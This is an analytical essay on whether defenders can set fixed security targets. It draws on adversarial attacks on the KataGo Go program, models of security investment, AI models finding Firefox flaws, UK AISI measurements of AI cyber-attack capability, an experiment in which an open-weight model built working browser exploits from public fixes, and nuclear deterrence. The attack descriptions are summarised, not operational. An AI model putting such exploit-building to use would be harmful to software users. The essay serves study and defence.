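| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
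| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Each loss to Cepheus is uncertain by about 2.5 either way. The 2009 program did at least as well in play as its predecessor, although its exploitability was 65% higher. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and the 2009 program would lose more than half that against its ideal opponent. The program's designers had used a technique that let them model the game in finer detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. Competition results didn't reveal the weakness, because none of the competitors was the ideal opponent. Between 2011 and 2012, exploitability fell by almost two-thirds with no clear change in results against Cepheus.

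Members of the public could play Cepheus online. The researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, sorted them into five groups by their results in half of those hands, and measured each group on the other half to avoid mistaking luck for skill. The weakest group lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the strongest lost 87 thousandths. So playing safe gives up less in poker than in rock-paper-scissors. Every throw does equally well against equal mixing, so a weak player can't make a mistake against it. But someone who folds a pair of aces loses money to Cepheus, even though Cepheus plays the same way against everybody. A strategy tailored to the weakest players would presumably win more from them, at the risk of losing to someone else.

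### The attacks on KataGo

Go also has a guaranteed value, since it is a finite game for two players with opposed interests. But the board allows roughly 10¹⁷² positions, too many for anyone to compute a strategy that secures this value or to calculate how exploitable a Go program is. Researchers can only search for an opponent that beats the program, and whatever that opponent wins is a lower bound on its exploitability.

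Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing itself. They trained an attacker by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the network's internal workings.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above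 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

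Yet the attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs who lose to KataGo, and no set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon lost all 50 games against one updated version. After further training against the new KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 steps, using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine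 rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was causing the problem.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Wins for a newly trained ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
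| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a trend, since both the attackers and the defenders differed. Search still helps. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. The nine rounds also helped. A fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096.

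In those nine rounds, both sides could usually beat all of their opponent's earlier versions, which counts as escalation by the biologists' test for parasites and hosts. But KataGo, the defender, never learned a general defense against the rings. They differed in size, position and what lay inside them, and KataGo had to learn each variation separately. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can teach a novice to defend against all of them. KataGo also had unrelated weaknesses. One attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

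Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But a successful attacker still needed only a fraction of the computing power used for the defender's whole training, in one case less than 5%. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays equal opponents may never encounter certain mistakes. They also suggest other training methods, including one that has found approximately unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with a far larger tree of possible games than Go.

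The latest version of KataGo they tested is from May 2024, so their results don't show whether today's version would lose to a new attacker. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still gives the original 97% result as its example of a strong program with a hidden weakness. It also describes a way to search for such weaknesses without training an attacker, which could make them easier to find.

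### Where the guarantee runs out

The minimax theorem applies only when the players' options are limited. Suppose two people each write down a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever method one player uses to choose, even a random one, an opponent who knows it can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Neither player can guarantee anything better than near-certain defeat, so the game has no value in von Neumann's sense. This opponent is the rival from the argument against fixed targets, who can always answer *x* with *x* + 1. If the rules cap the numbers at 50, writing 50 guarantees at least a draw.

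The players' interests also have to be completely opposed. A country at war can still ask what it could secure against the most damaging response, but the enemy may not want to respond that way if it would ruin both sides. Preparing for that response could then waste a great deal of effort.

The guarantee also requires both sides to follow rules that the strategist knows. Cepheus, a poker program, loses almost nothing to any strategy within the rules, but it has no guarantee against an opponent who can see its cards. Generals and security engineers rarely know everything the other side might do.

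Even when the rules are known, the strategy may be too hard to find. The usual Go board has 19 lines each way, but beginners often play on a board with nine. KataGo's developers publish opening books for the smaller board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the move sequences the books count as draws have stayed that way since the previous edition, but some other evaluations changed a lot. The books are strong evidence about good play, but unlike Schaeffer's work, they don't prove anything.

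With three or more players, the others can team up against one. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. When all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average. But if two secretly agree on the same side before each round, the third differs from them half the time and pays 2, losing 1 a round on average. The third player can't guarantee a better average than that.

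Finally, the best result a player can guarantee may still be a loss. In the two-player poker game that Bowling and colleagues solved, the dealer's advantage is worth about 89 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the other player should expect to lose at least that much on average to a perfect dealer. Card players take turns dealing, which evens this out. An outnumbered army can't swap positions with its opponent, and the best it can guarantee may be a slower defeat.

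In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two.

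The newspapers describe cautious play for territory and one well-timed fight in the second game, so this seems to have been a victory for ordinary good Go. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. It may have learned this in training, where its opponent was as good as it was and a reckless move that might have fooled a human would only make a losing position worse.

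## Security against attackers who adapt

Floods and storms hit a building's weak points only by chance, but burglars and hackers look for them. When the owner strengthens one, the attackers try another. Planning for security therefore differs from planning for accidents, even when the damage would be the same.

Suppose a storm has a 6% chance each year of getting into a warehouse through the roof, a 3% chance through the door and a 1% chance through the window. The total risk is about 10%. Halving the roof's risk lowers the total to 7%, and halving the roof's risk again lowers the total to 5.5%. Now suppose a burglar has the same chance of getting in at each point but can make only one attempt. He chooses the roof and succeeds 6% of the time. Halving the roof's risk lowers his chance to 3%, but halving it again doesn't lower his chance any further, because he can use the door instead. To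 get his chance below 3%, the owner has to strengthen the door as well, and to get it below 1%, the window too.

The attackers that beat KataGo did much the same when they switched to a slightly different ring.

### Three meanings of "secure"

People who want to be secure may want to keep every attacker out, to make breaking in not worth the effort, or to look like a harder target than others. All three goals are adversarial, but only the third is positional, like the bank's aim of having a better door than its neighbour. Every house in a street can achieve the second goal at once, since better locks can make all of them not worth robbing.

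A defender who wants to prevent every intrusion has to allow for the most damaging attack, like a player working out a guaranteed value, but without a full list of the opponent's moves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that the software industry had long considered it unrealistic to bring successful attacks to zero. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it.) Software makers instead tried, it said, to make attacks so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use up such a costly asset.

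A defender who aims to make attacks cost more than they're worth can set a fixed target if the attacker's possible gain is limited, as with the burglar who won't spend two million to steal one million. But the target is an amount of money the attacker would have to spend, so the defender has to check that it's still met whenever attacks get cheaper.

Being less attractive than other targets is often the easiest security goal to meet, but it works only when attackers can't attack everyone. If burglars can rob only ten of a town's hundred houses, a household is safe once ten others are easier to rob. If a hacker's software can try all hundred in an afternoon, each household has to make itself not worth attacking, however secure the others are.

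### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of security spending. The model treats protection as an ordinary investment, which a firm should buy until the next dollar spent would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

- *t* is the probability of an attack, and λ is what a successful one would cost the firm. Their product is *L*.
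- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing on protection. The expected loss is then *vL*.
- *z* is the amount the firm spends.

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always lowers the probability of a breach, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite amount lowers it to zero. The firm cares only about its average result. One of the two families of curves they analyse can be written as an exponential decline, where spending *z* reduces the probability from *v* to ve^(−az) and *a* measures how well protection works. The firm's total cost is the remaining expected loss plus the spending:

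vLe^(−az) + z

This is lowest when one more dollar saves exactly one dollar, so that avLe^(−az) = 1. Solving for *z* gives

z = ln(avL)/a

Dividing this by the expected loss, *vL*, gives the share ln(k)/k, where *k* is *avL*. The share is highest when *k* equals *e*, about 2.718, where it is 1/e, or about 37%. The other family of curves has the same upper limit, so in both cases the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection.

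A firm that faces one attack a year, with a 50% chance of losing $2 million, has an expected annual loss of $1 million. How much it should spend on security depends on the cost of halving the risk.

| Cost of each halving of the risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $61,000 | $14,000 |
| $100,000 | $279,000 | $144,000 |
| $255,000 | $368,000 | $368,000 |
| $500,000 | $236,000 | $721,000 |
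| $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The firm spends the most on protection when its cost is moderate. When protection is cheap, the firm soon has enough, and when it is expensive, the firm does better to accept more of the risk. The firm's most vulnerable data may not deserve the most money, because they may be too expensive to protect.

The 37% limit depends on these curves. If a $900,000 device removed the whole $1 million risk and nothing cheaper helped, the firm should spend 90% of that $1 million to buy it.

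A more serious limitation for the question of fixed targets is that *t* and *v* don't respond to anything the firm does. Tyler Moore, who researches the economics of security, states this assumption explicitly in a lecture, *Security Metrics, Security Investment Models and Intro to R*. Such models start by taking the attacker as given, with a fixed probability of attack, and leave out strategic behaviour. The model treats a hacker's choices as random events, so it naturally has a stopping point.

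If the attacker responds to the firm's defenses, the firm's best level of spending can rise or fall. Suppose each halving of a hacker's chance of success costs the firm $100,000, an attempt costs him $12,000, and the data would be worth $400,000 to him. He will give up once his chance of success falls below 3%, because an attempt then brings in less than $12,000 on average. Getting from 50% to 3% takes just over four halvings and costs the firm about $406,000. That is 41% of the expected loss, which is above the model's maximum. But it stops the attacks, so the firm does better than if it spent $279,000 and faced a total cost of about $420,000.

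Or suppose the hacker stays and his tools improve, doubling his chance of success every year. The firm then has to pay to halve that chance again each year to keep its risk the same. If he could undo each of the firm's improvements within a week, most of the spending would be wasted.

### Key length as a fixed target

Encryption comes closest to a defence that a designer can finish in advance. A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. If the cipher is sound, an outsider can do little better than try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a billion billion (10¹⁸) keys a second.

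| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 128 bits | about 10¹³ years |
| 138 bits | about 10¹⁶ years |
| 256 bits | about 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

Even with a 128-bit key, trying every possibility would take the attacker several hundred times the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. On average the attacker would find the right key halfway through, which is still far too long. Computers 1,000 times faster would cut the full search to about 10¹⁰ years, but adding ten bits to the key would multiply the work by 1,024 and more than cancel the gain.

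Those bits add little work for the defender. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the defender about 40% more work but multiplies the number of keys the attacker has to try by 2¹²⁸. Attackers respond to longer keys by buying faster computers, but no computer anyone could build would keep up. The third premise of the argument against fixed targets, that responses keep pace at every level, is false here.

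A designer can still set the target too low. In 1977 the American government adopted DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys, as its standard. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

A new mathematical shortcut could also make a long key inadequate. The best published shortcuts against full AES with a 128-bit key reduce the work by a factor of about four, equivalent to shortening the key by two bits, but nobody has proved that these are the best possible. RSA, a cipher used to set up secure connections, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Mathematicians know much faster ways to do this than trying every possible factor, so RSA keys typically have 2,048 bits or more.

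Quantum computers are another exception, and their effect depends on the cipher. Grover's algorithm would search 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps. At a billion steps a second that would still take nearly 600 years, and dividing the work among many machines would help much less than it does with ordinary computers. Switching to 256-bit keys brings the number of steps back to 2¹²⁸. Shor's algorithm, however, would let a large enough quantum computer quickly factor the numbers RSA relies on, and longer keys would add little to the work. Defenders therefore have to switch from RSA to a different kind of cipher, and the American standards agency NIST published the first replacements in 2024.

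Attackers usually get around the cipher instead of breaking it, either by tricking someone into giving up a password or by reading the message before the sender's computer encrypts it. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) describe another route in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. An administrator can set up Firefox to record its encryption keys, which could let another program read all of the user's encrypted web traffic. A longer key wouldn't help, because the other program would have the key. Firefox now warns users when its keys are being recorded.

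### What happens when both sides invest more

Software security has no simple equivalent of adding a bit to an encryption key. Attackers and defenders search the same code for flaws, and better tools help both. In the Tullock contest, doubling both sides' efforts leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) presents two simple models in which the odds do change, one of ground invasions and one of attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In each, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

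Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a defender and an attacker independently find the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When an attacker and a defender both search very little for flaws, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. When both search almost everything, the attacker finds nearly all the flaws, but the defender has already fixed them. Defending a border works similarly. A few soldiers on each side can't do much, larger armies can break through gaps in the defense, and still larger ones leave no gaps.

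"Enough" in this calculation depends heavily on the number of flaws. If the program has 1,000 flaws instead of ten and each side finds 99.9% of them, the attacker still gets in 63% of the time. Each side has to find about 99.99% to bring the attacker's chance down to 10%.

The two searches may also overlap more than chance predicts. If both sides use the same AI model and it tends to find the same flaws, a defender who runs it first can fix most of what the attacker would find, but the attacker does better if their models have different blind spots. The calculation also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed and that the defender fixes them as soon as it finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that their result could help in understanding AI that scales up existing human abilities, but whether AI moves software security into the stage that favours defenders depends largely on whether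 those two assumptions hold.

### Whether software flaws can run out

Mozilla's experience in 2026 is the best public test so far of the idea that AI could find all of a program's flaws. An early search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws. Firefox 150 fixed them in April.

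Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all. It argued that attackers had benefited from being able to spend months of expert effort on a single flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and Mythos couldn't. An elite human researcher could also have found every flaw that Mythos did. Mozilla took this as a sign that AI would not keep turning up strange new kinds of flaw, since programmers design software like Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about.

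Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) gives more detail. Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. In April it received 423, and more than 100 people contributed code. One of the flaws the post describes was 15 years old, another was 20, and a third was in code that researchers had already tested heavily with automated tools.

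Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even with a high-severity flaw, an attacker usually needs other flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment meant to contain the damage. Mozilla doesn't normally test whether each flaw leads to a working attack, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws.

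The May post also says that Mozilla hadn't yet run out of flaws to find. Later results support this. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, OpenAI used its model GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched the code with several generations of leading models. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought. Some of the 81 may be in code written after the earlier searches. But if many are older, the earlier models had run out of flaws they could find while many still remained.

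Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed another 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high. Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one public entry and now lists them separately, so Tamindir warns against comparing this number with the number of entries for earlier releases. Mozilla's monthly figures, however, counted the individual fixes inside those groups. Compared with those figures, this one October release contained several times as many fixes as a typical month in 2025.

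More fixes don't necessarily mean that Firefox is less secure, since the flaws were there before anyone found them. If equally thorough searches each find fewer flaws than the last, that is evidence that fewer remain. The overlap between independent searches also helps estimate how many are left. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The first search found half of the flaws that the second did, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total near 200 and leaves about 60 that neither search found. If the two searches tend to miss the same flaws, the true number left is higher.

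Even if today's code has a finite number of flaws, programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 30 a month, and defenders find and fix 20% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 150, because 20% of 150 is 30. If better tools let defenders find and fix 60% a month, it settles at 50. If programmers then add 60 a month, it rises to 100. The number never reaches zero, though it may become small enough that finding a flaw costs attackers more than the flaw is worth.

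Mozilla's answer is to scan each change before it enters the browser, which would reduce the number of new flaws. But AI may increase that number by writing more code. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of its flaws could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Google also fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is fairly optimistic that his engineers can fix flaws before criminals use them. If the stock of flaws really is running out, the 27% should eventually fall.

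### How fast attackers are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well models can attack systems. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports how long a task models can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

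In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold in a year, based on models released since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The measure was close to its limit by then. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI restricts how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable. Without that restriction, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. Most of the human times are experts' estimates, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks.

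AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed another simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. But these networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access to them. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well the models would do against defended real-world systems.

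These results are consistent with Mozilla's. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses, which is why Mythos Preview did well in AISI's tests and also found the 271 flaws in Firefox. AISI measures how fast that skill is growing. This growth would move both sides down the table of shares above, but AISI's measurements can't show which side benefits more. One reason for concern is that defenders aren't finished until users have installed the fix, and attackers can start on it before then.

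### The gap between a fix and an update

Firefox's code is public, so a fix is often visible before users receive it. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether an AI model could do this by itself. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run.

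GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours to build an attack on each version of Firefox, using only the information available on the day that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project against Firefox cost more than $100,000.

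The published fixes were not always enough. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would resist a better model or better instructions. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

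The experiment shows that finding more flaws can create a new risk. Attackers learn where to look from each fix, so fixing hundreds of flaws in a browser gives them hundreds of hints. Keeping the code private would help for now, but AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has already shown Mythos doing this with Windows.

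Defenders can shorten the gap, and both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the model needed less than two days. Mozilla therefore also plans to publish some fixes at different times, as Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker may need one flaw to take over the part of Firefox that displays a page and another to escape from its sandbox. If Mozilla publishes the two fixes separately, an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the other.

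Some defences don't require finding each flaw. Researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, shared templates from which other objects in the program copy their behaviour. Mozilla changed Firefox so that nobody could alter these templates in the privileged part of the browser, rather than fixing each case. It later read the logs of its AI searches for flaws and found that the models had tried this route many times and failed. They did find sandbox escapes by other routes.

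## Minimum deterrence: when a nuclear force is large enough

A bank can protect its money by making a robbery cost more than the robber could gain. Nuclear deterrence uses the same reasoning, except that the attacker's losses come after the attack. A government that expects to lose its own cities if it destroys another country's has little reason to attack. Minimum deterrence is the doctrine that a nuclear force is large enough once it is certain to be able to inflict unacceptable damage after being attacked. If that is right, a country that can already do this needs no more weapons, however many its rival builds.

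Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack would fail. Eliason and Lynch write in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that denial has generally been more reliable, since an invader can see the troops in its path but may think a threat to retaliate is a bluff. Nuclear weapons changed this because a defence against them has to be almost perfect. If a defence stopped 95% of 1,000 incoming warheads, the other 50 could still destroy 50 cities.

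### Weapons that don't have to fight each other

The American strategist Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), one of the first books on what the atomic bomb meant for war. He argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to prevent them. In a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he wrote that an aggressor who has to fear retaliation gains little by destroying the enemy's cities first.

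Brodie also argued that more bombs would eventually stop being useful, because a country has only so many cities and an attacker would bomb the most important ones first. The United States had 92 cities with at least 100,000 people, and Brodie thought that bombs would achieve far less once cities of that size were gone. Any conflict would have some useful number of bombs, and any beyond that would be a luxury. If 2,000 were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy entirely, it would matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000.

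Battleships, unlike nuclear weapons, had to fight their own kind, so a navy had to replace its ships when a rival launched some with longer-range guns. Brodie later drew the general lesson that a rival's better weapons don't make yours useless if the two don't have to fight each other. An old missile that reaches a city does the same damage whether the rival's missiles are old or new. The number of missiles that must get through depends on the target country's cities. The first premise of the argument against fixed targets is that the level one side needs depends on its rival's level, and that premise is false for this number.

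A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objected that the difference between 2,000 and 6,000 bombs matters if either side destroys the other's bombs or defends against them. That's correct, and Brodie had seen part of the problem. He pointed out that a country with 5,000 bombs that needed 500 to hit their targets could lose nine out of every ten. He also thought nobody could work out the useful number precisely in advance, so building exactly that many would be poor strategy.

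### How much damage is enough

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to work out how large a nuclear force the United States needed. His test, "assured destruction", was that the United States should still be able to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a Soviet attack. In 1964, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, he calculated that 400 equivalent megatons would do this.

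A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT. Equivalent megatons adjust for the fact that one big bomb wastes much of its energy on places it has already flattened. The area that a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a warhead with a yield of *Y* megatons counts as

Y^(2/3)

equivalent megatons. A one-megaton warhead counts as 1, a ten-megaton warhead as about 4.6, and a warhead of 100 kilotons (a tenth of a megaton) as about 0.22. McNamara's 400 could therefore be 400 warheads of one megaton or about 1,860 of 100 kilotons.

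McNamara's analysts also calculated how the damage would grow with the number of warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their work gives these results:

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed | Added by the last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% | 15 points of population, 59 of industry |
| 200 | 21% (about 52 million) | 72% | 6 points of population, 13 of industry |

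The first 100 warheads meet the test for industry. The next 100 reach the lower end of the range for population, but they kill fewer than half as many people as the first 100 and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. That leaves only 28% of industry for any further warheads to destroy. Even if each additional 100 warheads killed another 6% of the population, it would take about 267 warheads in total to reach 25%. Because returns are falling, it would take more, so 400 is a plausible figure for the top of McNamara's range.

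The calculations probably understate the damage. *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, 1985) observed that they seem to leave out radioactive fallout and what would happen to the survivors once the economy collapsed. It estimated that about 50 equivalent megatons would be enough to destroy half of the Soviet Union's urban area by blast and fire.

The curve shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, which depends largely on how many people and factories were in the biggest cities. A more basic problem is that this doesn't establish how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the office that did the calculations, called the 20 to 25% figure a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

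McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, strongly disagreed. In an essay that Feiveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as the result of a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. If he was right, a threat to deliver 400 was many times larger than necessary.

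Other officials also disagreed about the number. Brookings collected these estimates:

| Year | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Admiral Arleigh Burke, head of the navy | 232 warheads to destroy the Soviet Union |
| 1960 | General Maxwell Taylor | "A few hundred" missiles |
| 1964 | McNamara | 400 equivalent megatons |
| 1977 | President Carter, asking about possible cuts | 200 to 250 missiles and bombers, with at most 2,000 warheads |
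| 1990 | Harold Brown, former defence secretary | 1,000 warheads |
| Early 1990s | Thomas Reed, former air force secretary | About 5,000 warheads, give or take 20% |
| 1995 | National Security Council staff proposal | 2,500 warheads |

Burke and McNamara estimated what had to reach the Soviet Union, while Brown, Reed and the 1995 proposal gave the size of a whole force. Even the three whole-force figures from the 1990s differ by a factor of five, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the 1995 proposal.

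The estimates also depended on which targets each official wanted to hit. Feiveson and colleagues report that while the navy was arguing that 232 missiles could destroy Russia, the air force's bomber command was adding 645 airfields to its target list. By the mid-1960s the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, many of them short-range battlefield weapons. Its planners wanted to be able to strike military forces as well as cities, and McNamara's 400 was never a limit on the arsenal.

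### From warheads that arrive to warheads in stock

Even a government that wanted only to retaliate would have to own more warheads than it needed to deliver. An attack would destroy some, others would fail, and defences might stop some of the rest. The force needed is

warheads that must arrive ÷ (share that survives × share that works × share that gets past defences)

Suppose 400 must arrive and 80% of the survivors work.

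| Survive the attack | Get past defences | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 100% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 20,000 |

The number of weapons that must arrive is the same in every row, but the force needed grows twentyfold. Deterrence by retaliation is therefore an adversarial goal, like protecting a bank vault, because the force each country needs depends on how well the other can destroy or intercept its weapons. It isn't a positional goal, because both countries can be safe from attack at the same time.

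Burke's plan included this kind of allowance. He wanted 45 submarines with 16 single-warhead missiles each, and 29 of the submarines always at sea. That comes to 720 missiles, with 464 at sea, twice the 232 he wanted to deliver. If the Soviet Union had destroyed every submarine in port and half the missiles at sea, there would still have been enough left.

Planners can't know any of these shares for certain, and the effects of cautious guesses multiply. If the true shares are 50%, 80% and 100%, but planners assume 40%, 70% and 80% to be safe, they'll ask for about 1,790 warheads when 1,000 would be enough. The rival sees 1,790 warheads and makes cautious guesses of its own, which leads to a security dilemma in which each side builds more in response to the other.

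### Wohlstetter's warning

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence was not automatic, though many people in the 1950s thought it had become so once both superpowers had the bomb. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published his essay in 1959. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote (quoted in The Defense Post, 2024). If the Soviet Union could catch American bombers on the ground, as Japan had caught the fleet at Pearl Harbor, it might be tempted to attack in a crisis.

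If a country's weapons are vulnerable, buying more of them is an expensive way to keep the ability to retaliate. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 bombs at 20 airfields, and a surprise attack with two warheads per airfield destroys 80% of the airfields. The four surviving airfields hold 200 bombs, of which 160 work. If the country buys another 1,000 bombs and keeps them at the same airfields, 320 will survive and work, which is short of the 400 required, and the attacker still needs only 40 warheads. If the country instead spreads the original 1,000 bombs over 200 airfields, the attacker needs 400 warheads.

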